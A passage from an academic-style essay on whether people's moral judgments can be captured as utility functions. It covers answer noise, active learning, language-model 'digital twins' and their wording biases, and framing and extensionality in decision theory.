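Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this circularity by estimating each person's weights from the other pairs. Answers were still less stable on the pairs that should have been difficult for that person. The study used eight features and up to five sessions, and people departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. The true rates may be higher, because only 404 of the 1,410 people recruited passed the attention checks in at least three sessions and could be included in the analysis, and they were probably among the more careful participants.

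### The limit that noise sets

If a person's answers vary at random, even a perfect model of their values will sometimes fail to predict what they say. We can estimate how often by comparing their answers from two sessions. Suppose the person has a fixed verdict on each case, and each answer departs from it with probability e, independently of every other answer. The two answers to a case disagree when exactly one departs from the verdict. This has probability 2e(1 − e), because either answer could be the one that departs, each with probability e(1 − e). If both depart, they agree and the researcher sees no error.

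If the sessions disagree on 15 per cent of questions, e is about 8 per cent. A model that correctly predicted every verdict would match about 92 per cent of the person's single answers. No model could do better, because the departures are unpredictable. The table gives the same calculation for other rates of disagreement, including the lowest, average and highest rates of reversal that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found (8, 14 and 20 per cent).

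| Disagreement between two sessions | Implied e | Best possible match with single answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4.2% | 95.8% |
| 14% | 7.6% | 92.4% |
| 15% | 8.2% | 91.8% |
| 20% | 11.3% | 88.7% |

The kidney studies compare each answer with the person's usual one, so their instability figures correspond to e, not to the disagreement between two sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer to the hard pair about 14 per cent of the time, which limits a model's accuracy to about 86 per cent. If everyone were equally unstable, two sessions would disagree on that pair about 24 per cent of the time. The hard kidney choices were therefore probably less stable than the average sacrificial dilemma, although the figure of 14 per cent appears in both studies.

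The calculation also assumes that e is the same for everyone. Suppose instead that 70 per cent of people always give their fixed verdict and 30 per cent toss a coin. Two sessions would again disagree 15 per cent of the time, because the coin-tossers would contradict themselves on half their answers. But the best possible match would be only 85 per cent. The assumption of independence may fail too. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, the sessions will agree more often, and we'll underestimate e.

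Economists face a similar difficulty when they test whether people's preferences are stable. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) points out that each of its tests also tests assumptions about the noise. A failed test might therefore mean that preferences changed, or only that the noise differed from what was assumed.

The 92 per cent limit applies to predicting single answers, but we can still find the verdicts behind them by repeating the questions. If e is 8 per cent and we ask each question in three separate sessions, the majority answer will be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. Noise of this kind means that extraction takes more time and money, but it doesn't make extraction impossible in principle.

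The calculation fails if people's values really change between sessions. Suppose 15 per cent of people change their minds and everyone reports their current view without error. Answers would still differ between sessions 15 per cent of the time, but e would be zero. A model that accounted for the changes could match every answer, while a majority vote over three sessions might return a view the person had given up.

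### Noise or a change of mind?

A third session helps distinguish these possibilities. If someone has changed their mind for good, their third answer should match their second. If they have a fixed verdict but noisy answers, and their first two answers differ, either one is equally likely to be the mistake, so their third answer will match the second only half the time, whatever the value of e.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought back 241 of their participants for a third session. Verdicts that had reversed between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing again, compared with the rest. Only 16 per cent of participants reported changing their mind about any case because of further thought or discussion, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals between the first two sessions. Most of the instability over a few weeks therefore looks more like noise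 than like lasting changes of mind.

Some of what looks like noise may come from indifference. Boerstler and colleagues note that a person who is indifferent between two patients could choose either one without any change in their values. Answers might vary in the same way if the person finds the patients impossible to compare, but their preferences would then violate completeness.

People may also fill in missing facts differently on different days. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about kidney allocation for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, and some said they would need to know more about the patients to be sure of their choice. Someone who assumes on Monday that a patient's dependents are young children and on Friday that they are nearly adults has judged two different cases.

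Other interviewees changed their minds for a reason. Four of the 20 revised their opinion about whether a feature was relevant while explaining it. One had said a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, but decided when comparing two patients that being able to work was a sign of better quality of life. This change would count as an inconsistency in a study that recorded only choices.

Researchers have also looked for changes of mind by fitting a separate model to each of a person's sessions and checking whether the models agree. In the larger of the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, and models of different people agreed on 73 per cent. Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others. The comparison is uneven,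 though, because they fitted each model in the same-person comparison to a single session, and each model in the comparison between people to all of a person's sessions.

Boerstler and colleagues also simulated a chooser who applied a fixed list of priorities without error. Models fitted to that chooser's separate sessions agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly. Lack of data could therefore account for about half of the disagreement between one person's sessions. They take the rest as evidence that people change how they decide. But a person with fixed weights and noisy answers would also produce models that disagree, and the simulation can't rule this out because its chooser made no errors.

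The timing of the disagreements is better evidence. If answers were only noisy, two sessions should disagree equally often whether they were two days apart or eight. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports that agreement between a person's session models fell as the sessions got further apart, although the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). The researchers then divided participants into four groups by whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than average, and found three patterns:

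- The 147 people who were stable on both measures came to rely more heavily on the feature that mattered most to them. So did the 49 people with stable answers but less stable models.
- The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models kept using many features, and their models changed little.
- The 153 people who were unstable on both measures also used many features, and the weight they gave to each feature changed greatly from session to session.

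The third pattern may be partly an artefact. The researchers measured change by adding up the differences between consecutive sessions, so the total could only rise, and noise in the fitted weights would add to it. But for people in this group, models fitted to one session tended to predict their answers less well as more questions went by. Constant noise wouldn't cause this decline, though fatigue might if it made people answer more erratically.

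Models fitted to individuals using one common method also had a prediction error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both.

Even the orderly pattern in the first group has two interpretations. People who came to rely on one feature may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case their early answers better reflect their values. Or they may have been working out what they cared about, in which case we should prefer the later answers. We have to decide which changes count as revisions and which as damage, as Yudkowsky's account also requires, and we can't do that from choices alone. The researchers recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

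People's reports about themselves have limits too. At the end of the study, participants scored how much each feature had influenced them. These scores differed most from the fitted models in the groups with the most stable answers. People in these groups made choices that depended on very few features, but they said several others had mattered. The difference between the groups was barely significant, and it didn't appear when participants ranked the features instead of scoring them.

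### Rules that a weighted sum misses

A fitted model can also be wrong about how a person combines features. In a weighted sum, each extra dependent adds the same amount of utility, whatever else is true of the patient. Half of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed described thresholds or other rules that don't work this way. One treated having dependents as a yes-or-no matter, because losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Several counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five to ten years, which they had been told was the average life expectancy on dialysis. Two said that dependent children mattered only if the children or the patient were young.

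We can fix some of these failures by adding features to the model. A feature that is 1 for patients with any dependents and 0 for the rest would capture the yes-or-no rule, and a feature for being both young and a parent would capture a rule that combines the two. Each new feature adds a weight, and the person has to answer more questions for us to estimate it.

A rule that depends on how close the two patients are is harder to accommodate. One interviewee looked first at the years of life each patient would gain and considered dependents "only if the first factor is close." Suppose "close" means a difference of less than five years, and that the rule then favours the patient with more dependents. Consider three patients:

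| Patient | Life years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 |
| Ben | 14 | 1 |
| Carl | 18 | 0 |

Ana and Ben are close, so the rule favours Ana, who has more dependents. Ben and Carl are also close, so it favours Ben. But Ana and Carl are eight years apart, so it favours Carl. These preferences are circular, so no utility function fits them, however many features we add.

Nobody tested whether the interviewee would make all three choices, and a person who noticed the circle might well revise the rule. The example is still a problem for extraction, because a weighted sum would rank the three patients without showing that the person's rule produces no ranking.

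A model can also predict choices well with the wrong rule. Boerstler and colleagues fitted random forests, which combine many small decision trees and can represent thresholds, and the forests matched about 90 per cent of participants' choices. But many different rules give the same answer for most pairs of patients. A simple weighted sum would match the interviewee's rule whenever one patient gained many more years than the other. The two would differ mainly on close cases, where people's answers are also least stable.

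Weighted sums may still be useful. When Keswani and colleagues offered their interview participants five descriptions of how they might have decided, many chose the one that gave features different weights, although they could say which weights were larger but not how large they were. Some participants also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend to a hospital. The participants' explanations are good evidence that people think in terms of thresholds and priorities, but weaker evidence that these rules produced their choices.

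### Choosing each question from earlier answers

Answering sixty questions in each of ten sessions is demanding. Active learning reduces the number of questions by using a person's earlier answers to choose the next question whose answer will be as informative as possible.

Suppose we want to know how many extra years of life a particular person thinks would outweigh one dependent, and we assume the answer is between 0 and 16. We first ask about 8 years. If they say 8 years outweigh a dependent, we ask about 4 next, and if not, we ask about 12. Each answer halves the range, so four questions narrow it to a single year.

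Now suppose that the true figure is 6, but the person slips on the first question and says that 8 years aren't enough. The next questions will be about 12, then 10, then 9 years, and the person will truthfully answer that each is enough. The estimate will be between 8 and 9, and none of the later questions could have exposed the mistake. Randomly chosen questions would have included some below 8, which would have revealed the contradiction. Practical methods treat earlier answers as probably correct rather than certain, so they can recover from a slip, but they require more questions.

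The risk is greater because active learning concentrates on difficult questions. A question is informative when we can't predict the answer, often because the person finds the two options nearly equal. Boerstler and colleagues point out that we need these answers to learn where a person's preference switches from one option to the other, but that they are also the answers most likely to change.

Keswani and colleagues tested two active learning methods on simulated people and compared them with asking random questions. Some of the simulated people changed their weights partway through. When they weighed five features and changed early, the better method recovered quickly. When they weighed ten features and simplified their preferences after 20 or 30 questions, both methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the 50-question survey, and sometimes did worse, because the earlier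 questions had been chosen to learn the old preferences.

Active learning also needs the right class of model, because it estimates how informative a question is by assuming that the model has the right form. When the simulated people followed if-then rules but the method fitted a weighted sum, active learning had little or no advantage. It still helped when the mismatch was small, such as when only a few features interacted.

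The effect of noise depended on its source. If a simulated person had fixed weights but sometimes chose the wrong option when two utilities were close, the better method still outperformed random questions. If the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, the method kept its advantage only if the variation was small. Real people might be noisy in either way, and the repeat studies don't show which is more common.

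Finally, active learning gives each person a different sequence of questions but assumes that the sequence doesn't affect the answers. If earlier kidney cases affect answers to later ones, as happens with trolley cases, one chance difference between the answers of two people with the same values could lead to different questions, which could make their later answers differ more.

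## Can a language model stand in for a person's moral reasoning?

A language model is a program that takes any text and computes how probable each possible next word is. It can respond to an argument, unlike the models fitted to kidney choices, which take only lists of numbers. We can give it a person's life story, an argument about promises and a question, and ask it for the rating that person would give. Researchers call a language model set up this way a digital twin.

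Unlike a person, a language-model twin can be reset and given the same arguments in a different order. This would show whether the person's values are path dependent, but only if the twin were faithful to the person.

Capraro and colleagues used GPT-4 more modestly. They gave it the wording of each action in 61 sets of dictator-game instructions and asked how positively 1,000 people would rate the action on average. They proposed adding this score to a player's utility function, alongside money, and found that it helped explain how much people gave. But the score describes a population, not the single person a twin has to describe.

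### Building a twin and reading its answers

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and their views on society. To simulate someone, the researchers put the transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, into a language model's prompt (the text it receives) and told the model to imitate that person. The model stays the same for everyone. The alternative, fine-tuning, adjusts the model's internal numbers using examples of people's answers.

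We can read a rating from a twin in several ways. Suppose its probabilities for the next word are 50 per cent for "5", 30 per cent for "6" and 20 per cent for "2". If we sample, we pick one of these at random in proportion to its probability, so the rating will differ from run to run. If we always take the most probable word, we get 5. If we read the probabilities directly and use them to weight an average of the ratings, we get 4.7. We could also ask the twin to state how likely each answer is, as Park and colleagues did for 200 participants.

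A single sample can be very misleading. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 requests for advice on whether to pull the lever in the switch case. GPT-4o said yes 41.5 per cent of the time and no 30.7 per cent. In the rest, it mostly avoided the question. o1-mini said yes 99.2 per cent of the time. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends repeating the question even when the model always takes the most probable word, because small rounding differences and unannounced updates can still change the output.

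The probabilities are also ambiguous. If a twin gives 86 per cent to one kidney patient, that could mean the person would choose that patient 86 per cent of the time, or that there is an 86 per cent chance the person would always choose that patient. We could tell these apart only by asking the person repeatedly.

### Predicting one person's answers

The first version of Park and colleagues' paper, from November 2024, reported that the simulations were 85 per cent accurate on the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' attitudes. The researchers calculated this score by dividing each simulation's accuracy by how consistently the person answered when retaking the survey two weeks later. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), simulations given only a person's demographic details, such as age and race, scored about 70 per cent on the same measure.

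A 2026 revision repeats the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives the raw figures. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Simulations based on the interview matched them 69.4 per cent of the time, and adding each person's answers to other survey questions raised this to 72.8 per cent. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question would have scored 59.3 per cent. Dividing that by 79.5 gives 75 per cent, so a method can reach this adjusted score without using any information about the individual.

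A relative score of 100 per cent wouldn't mean a perfect copy either. If participants' inconsistencies were random and equally common in everyone, a perfect model would match 88 or 89 per cent of their single answers, well above the 79.5 per cent needed for that score.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used GPT-4.1 to build a digital twin of each person from answers to over 500 questions, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Their accuracy score gives partial credit for near misses, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. Random answers scored 0.629.

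| Information given to the model | Peng and colleagues: accuracy | Peng and colleagues: correlation | Park and colleagues: exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 | not listed |
| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 | 60.4% |
| Fullest personal record | 0.748 | 0.20 | 72.8% |

In Peng and colleagues' study, adding hundreds of a person's answers to demographic details barely improved the twins' accuracy, but it did improve the correlation between their predictions and people's actual answers. Suppose two demographically similar people rate themselves 2 and 4. Twins based only on demographics might predict 3 for both, while twins that also use the personal answers might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the second pair reproduces the two-point difference between the people.

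The correlation measures how well the twins' answers to a single question track the differences between people's answers. We could instead correlate one person's answers with their twin's across many questions, but that correlation can be high even if the twin captures nothing specific to the person. Nearly everyone thinks murder is worse than yelling at a waiter, so a generic model with no information about the person will rank most acts roughly as they do. The twin has to predict the person's answers better than that model before we can conclude that it captures anything specific to them.

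The two studies had different results on whether twins can do this. Peng and colleagues' twins gave answers closer to the generic model's than to those of the people they represented. In the 2026 revision of Park and colleagues' study, the fullest simulations matched the person 73 per cent of the time and the generic model 64 per cent. The newer model may partly explain the difference, although Peng and colleagues found no great improvement with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. I suspect the questions matter more. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a survey from other answers to the same survey, and the interviews gave a basis for inferring about four in ten of the answers. The questions in Peng and colleagues' new studies were less closely related to what the twins had been told, and an unfamiliar moral argument would be too.

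### Group averages and moral choices

Twins that represent individuals poorly can still be useful for estimating a group's average. Peng and colleagues found that their twins missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome, and calculated that this is about as accurate as averaging ten real people. The difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues' fullest simulations missed the human average by 0.16 standard deviations on survey questions.

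Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, suggest why language models reproduce average answers better than individual ones. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini simulate 14,000 respondents to a European survey, using each person's characteristics and personal values. Across 15 attitude questions, the simulated answers had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.26 with the matched person's answers, but 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer of people who shared that profile. Real people's answers had a correlation of 0.44 with that average, so the simulated answers were more typical of each profile than the real ones.

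Running the model again didn't recover the differences among people that their profiles left unexplained. The variation between runs was only 12 per cent as large. A utility function extracted this way might capture the values of a typical churchgoing teacher in Poland but miss whatever makes a particular teacher disagree with the others.

Results for moral choices are mixed. Peng and colleagues found higher correlations on questions about helping others, but lower ones where some answers were more socially desirable. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games for real money, including the dictator game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The fullest simulations, which drew on two-hour interviews about participants' lives, did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations were off by an average of 0.29, and the average choice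 was off by 0.28. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21.

### Rewording the question for a model

Twins have the tendencies of the language model that runs them, and some of these affect moral verdicts. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems about cooperation. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives a simple example of what was tested, in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The models tended to answer "no" both to "Do you leave the call to help?" and to "Do you stay on the call rather than help?"

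According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), people showed no such pull toward "no", though wording influenced them somewhat. The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Both biases reappeared in a second study with 474 new participants and in a third that used everyday conflicts from an internet forum.

The fourth study traced the biases to training. A version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned as a chatbot had both, but the version without that fine-tuning had neither. Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments, also had neither. Although Centaur lacked these biases, the twins that Peng and colleagues built from it performed worse than those based on GPT-4.1.

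Smaller changes can also alter a model's moral judgements. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models reversed 21 to 27 per cent of their verdicts when the story was told from another perspective, and 9 to 12 per cent when a rewrite nudged them toward a verdict. These rewrites may have changed what a reader would infer about the people involved, so a reversal was not necessarily an error.

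Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several of these effects in ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. The method compares two forms of a question. In one, "yes" endorses the act ("Do you approve?"), and in the other, "no" does ("Do you oppose?"). If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of endorsing the act in the two forms, then

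stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

Suppose that a model endorses the act 40 per cent of the time when endorsing it means answering "yes", and 80 per cent of the time when endorsing it means answering "no". Its stance is +0.2, slightly in favour, and its bias is −0.4, a pull toward "no". The first wording alone would suggest that the model leans against the act, and the second alone would overstate its support.

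The bias can come from the word "no", from its position as (usually) the second option, or from its meaning as a verdict against the proposal. Huang varied these separately. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6-Luna's bias was only −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, it still favoured whichever answer affirmed the proposal, by +0.42. Asking each question both ways would have missed this, because one of the answers is always affirmative.

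Letting the models reason before answering reduced some of the biases but not others. Changing the answer format worked better. Ratings on numerical scales were much more consistent across equivalent forms of a question than yes/no answers. Huang also had models state a decision in their own words, which a second model then classified. These decisions agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87). This is a reason to avoid yes/no questions when estimating a utility function from a twin, although Huang's models were answering as themselves and might behave differently when imitating someone.

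### Three sources of instability

When a twin gives a different answer to a reworded question, there are three possible reasons:

- **The person.** People's verdicts change with wording and also vary from week to week. A faithful copy should change in the same places and by similar amounts.
- **The model.** The pull toward "no" is the clearest example, since the people in the same experiments didn't have it. The model adds this to whatever it copies.
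- **Random sampling.** The program may simply have drawn a different word from the same probabilities.

We can measure the variation caused by random sampling by running the same prompt many times, and average it out. It is harder to separate the person's inconsistency from the model's. Making the twin more consistent isn't enough, because if the person sometimes changes their answer, an accurate twin should too. Peng and colleagues' twins were too consistent. For example, they failed to reproduce two well-known effects of adding a third option to a choice.

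The direct test is to give the person and the twin the same rewordings and compare how their ratings change in each case. Suppose we describe each of four acts twice, once neutrally and once emphasizing a broken promise. The table shows invented changes in rating from the neutral description to the other.

| Act | Person | Twin A | Twin B | Twin C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
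| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Only Twin A reproduces the person's sensitivity to wording. Twin B lacks it, and Twin C's judgments change by the same average amount as the person's but on different acts. Twins A and C would score equally well in a study that reported only averages.

The test needs two controls. One is the same model with no information about the person, which shows how it responds to the rewordings by default. The other is another person's twin. If your twin predicts how your answers change no better than theirs does, it has learned at most how people in general respond to wording.

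The test cases should also be new to the model. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect, a tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a well-known experiment but not in one the researchers had just designed. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the well-known experiment. A twin might likewise reproduce the textbook result for the disease problem without having captured anything about the person it imitates.

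Noise in the person's ratings limits what the test can show. Suppose a person's ratings of an identical question vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between one rating of each wording then has an error with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points (√2). If the person's true changes also vary between cases with a standard deviation of 1 point, even a perfect twin would have a correlation of only about 0.58 with the observed changes. Asking about each wording four times raises this to about 0.82. We can run the twin as often as we like, but a person asked repeatedly will get tired or start remembering their answers.

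### The closest existing experiment

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a partial version of this test in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They changed a few letters or words in each of 30 short moral scenarios. They then collected ratings from 374 people and four models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur) on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The table gives average ratings before and after the change for three scenarios.

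| Original act | Changed to | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | rats | −2.8, then 1.2 | −4.0, then −1.6 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.9, then 0.5 | −3.9, then −3.8 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully | 2.6, then −1.4 | 3.9, then 3.8 |

On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the changed scenarios, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. The changes moved people's average ratings by 2.2 points per scenario, compared with 0.4 for GPT-4o-mini and about 1.2 for Llama and Centaur. Testing only the original scenarios would have made the models seem to judge almost exactly as people do.

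However, these rewordings change the act, so people were right to change their ratings. The experiment therefore tests whether a model detects a morally important difference. A good twin must also copy a person's response to unimportant differences, which the experiment doesn't test. Different people rated the two versions, and the models weren't imitating anyone in particular, so the comparison is between group averages. The models are also old, and newer ones may distinguish shaving someone from shaming him.

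Park and colleagues tested group responses with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, by running its simulations through five published experiments, including one on how intent affects blame. The simulations did well at predicting which experiments would produce larger effects, but the fullest ones exaggerated the effects' size by a median factor of 4.9. If twins exaggerate responses to rewording in the same way, they might identify the cases in which a person is sensitive to wording but greatly overstate that sensitivity.

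*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) comes closer to individuals. It gave digital twins of 2,058 real people 16 classic tests of bias, using six models that included DeepSeek V4-Flash and gpt-oss-120b. The people had taken the tests twice, which showed how consistent their own answers were. But a twin that matches a person's answer to one version of a test may not match how that person's answer changes between versions.

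None of these studies ran the full test, which would give each person and their own twin repeated rewordings of the same moral cases. The people simulated in the last study may be suitable participants for it. They come from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset for building twins, and Peng and colleagues persuaded 1,784 of them to return for new experiments. Other researchers can use the data, but for privacy reasons they can't contact the participants.

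## Can judgments that depend on wording still be a utility function?

A perfect twin of a person would copy their sensitivity to wording, so it might rate the same act differently under two descriptions. A utility function over acts can't do this because it gives each act a single value, but a utility function over descriptions can treat the two descriptions as separate inputs. Economists and philosophers have proposed several such changes to what the function takes as input. To judge whether they help, we first need to know the purpose of extensionality, the requirement that an act get the same rating however it is described, and what a person loses by violating it.

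### Why the description shouldn't matter

In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics* (1981), the economist Kenneth Arrow treats extensionality as so basic to rationality that people rarely notice they are assuming it. Extensionality means that a person's choice should depend on which options are open to them, not on how those options are described. His example is a consumer whose income and prices all double. If they could buy 50 loaves with $100 at $2 each, they can still buy 50 with $200 at $4 each. Because the possible purchases are the same, economists assume that the consumer will buy the same things.

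Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, rank the main assumptions behind expected utility by how compelling they are. They rank cancellation lowest, then transitivity, with dominance and invariance at the top. Cancellation requires people to ignore any circumstance in which all their options lead to the same result, and the independence condition is one version of it. Dominance requires people to take an option that is better in one circumstance and at least as good in every other. Invariance is another name for extensionality.

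When experiments showed that people violate cancellation or transitivity, many theorists dropped the condition and built a weaker theory of rational choice. Tversky and Kahneman argue that theorists can't do the same with invariance. A theory without it might describe people more accurately, but it would no longer be a theory of how to choose well. They conclude that no single theory can both describe how people choose and set a standard for choosing well.

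Their definition of invariance also depends partly on what the person would consider the same problem. If the person would, on reflection, regard two descriptions as equivalent, they should make the same choice under both, even without reflecting.

### Two sensible choices that add up to a bad one

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices, after looking at both.

| Decision | Option | Chose it |
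|---|---|---|
| First | A: gain $240 for certain | 84% |
| First | B: 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| Second | C: lose $750 for certain | 13% |
| Second | D: 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

Most people avoided risk with gains and took a risk with losses, and 73 per cent chose both A and D. Only 3 per cent chose both B and C.

Someone with A and D always gains $240 and has a 75% chance of also losing $1,000, so they end up either $240 ahead or $760 behind. Someone with B and C always loses $750 and has a 25% chance of also gaining $1,000, so they end up either $250 ahead or $750 behind.

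| Combination | One time in four | Three times in four |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain $240 | lose $760 |
| B and C | gain $250 | lose $750 |

B and C together come out $10 better whether luck is good or bad. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the options in this combined form, people always chose the better one. The original pattern also appeared in a smaller version with real money.

This is a better argument for extensionality than an appeal to intuition, because the person already cares about the loss. Anyone who wants more money has a reason to regret choosing A and D, and the participants were very surprised to learn what they had done.

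The argument is weaker for moral choices, because adding up lives, promises and wrongs, unlike adding up dollars, takes a moral view about which of them can offset the others. Suppose an official faces the same numbers in lives. A would save 240 people in the north, C would cause 750 deaths in the south, and B and D are the corresponding gambles. An official who cares only about the total number of survivors should choose B and C. Another might think that rescuing people in the north doesn't make up for causing deaths in the south. For that official, it is a mistake to subtract the deaths from the lives saved, and choosing A and D isn't plainly worse.

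### Giving utilities to descriptions

Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, propose defining utility on descriptions. Their language is a set of sentences about the choice. A "situation" is a complete and consistent description in that language, and the utility function gives each situation a number. Standard game theory is the special case in which the sentences state only what each player does.

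One of their examples adds a moral feeling to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice and Bob get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets 0. The language also contains the sentence "Bob expects Alice to betray him". Alice hates to prove Bob's low opinion of her right, so she loses 6 units of utility if she betrays him when he expects it. Betrayal then gives her −1 at best, while cooperation gives her at least 0, so she cooperates. If he doesn't expect betrayal, the usual payoffs apply and she betrays him. Her choice changes although the payments stay the same, so no utility function over payments can fit her behavior.

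With this flexibility, a game may have no equilibrium, which is a situation where each player does what is best for them and correctly expects what the other will do. Here, Alice cooperates if Bob expects betrayal and betrays him if he doesn't, so the game has no equilibrium, even if the players may choose at random.

Bob's expectation is a fact about the world, but a language can also distinguish sentences that report the same facts. It could include both descriptions of Nina, who stayed with an injured stranger instead of driving her friend to the airport, without any rule connecting them. The person's utility function could then fit both verdicts by giving +1 to the first description and −1 to the second. But it would be giving two numbers to a single act. Somebody deciding whether to do the same would need a further rule for choosing the description, which the utility function doesn't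 contain.

A language can also give different facts the same description. Capraro and colleagues suggest that shoppers may place $59.98 and $59.99 in one price range and $60 in the next, which would explain why so many prices end in 99 cents. They explain Allais's gambles similarly. In the original version, most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

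Suppose a person thinks of 89 per cent as "likely", 10 and 11 per cent as "unlikely" and 1 per cent as "a slight chance", and treats these words as probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.025. Suppose also that winning nothing has a utility of −10, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 3. The first gamble is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.025 × (−10) = 0.95, slightly less than the certain million. In the second choice, the person treats the 10 and 11 per cent chances as equal, so they choose the larger prize. The rounded probabilities add up to 1.025, so the person isn't quite following the rules of probability. This could matter a great deal in ethics, because a doctor who called every risk of 5 per cent or less "a slight chance" would see no benefit in reducing a patient's risk of death from 4 per cent to 1 per cent.

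### Acts as programs in the person's own language

*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) describes a person's options as small programs, without assuming a list of states of the world and outcomes in advance. The programs are built from simple acts and from tests, which are yes-or-no statements about the world. If t is a test and a and b are acts, then "if t then a, else b" is also an act. The person also has a theory, which is the set of statements they take for granted.

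Blume and colleagues prove that the person's preferences among programs fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy a form of cancellation that also guarantees transitivity. We can then construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities so that the person prefers one program to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. If the person can't compare some programs, we use a set of utility functions or a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the person prefers one program to another only when it has higher expected utility under every member of the set.

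The same condition makes the person indifferent between two programs whenever their own theory implies that the programs do the same thing. So Blume and colleagues keep extensionality, but only for the equivalences the person recognizes.

Suppose a minister is deciding whether to fund a treatment for 600 people, and considers two rules:

- If 200 people will be saved, fund it. Otherwise, don't.
- If 400 people will die, fund it. Otherwise, don't.

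A minister whose theory includes "200 will be saved exactly when 400 will die" must be indifferent between these rules. A minister whose theory lacks this statement may prefer the first, because that theory allows for a state in which 200 people are saved but 400 don't die. Blume and colleagues suggest measuring the strength of a framing effect by the total probability a person gives to states that a better-informed observer would rule out. If the second minister gives 20 per cent to "200 saved but not 400 dead" and 10 per cent to "400 dead but not 200 saved", the measure is 30 per cent.

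This explanation works well if framing effects come from people failing to notice that two descriptions mean the same thing. It explains less when people know all the facts and still react differently to the words, as they seemed to when experimenters used either "boost" or "donate" to describe giving.

*Language-based Decisions* (2021) extends the approach to acts of the form "do φ", where φ is a sentence to make true, such as "nobody here goes hungry tonight". The meaning of the act depends on the closest state in which the sentence is true, and closeness depends on the person's own view of the world. Two people could disagree about the act because they imagine different ways of carrying it out.

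### Choosing within a frame

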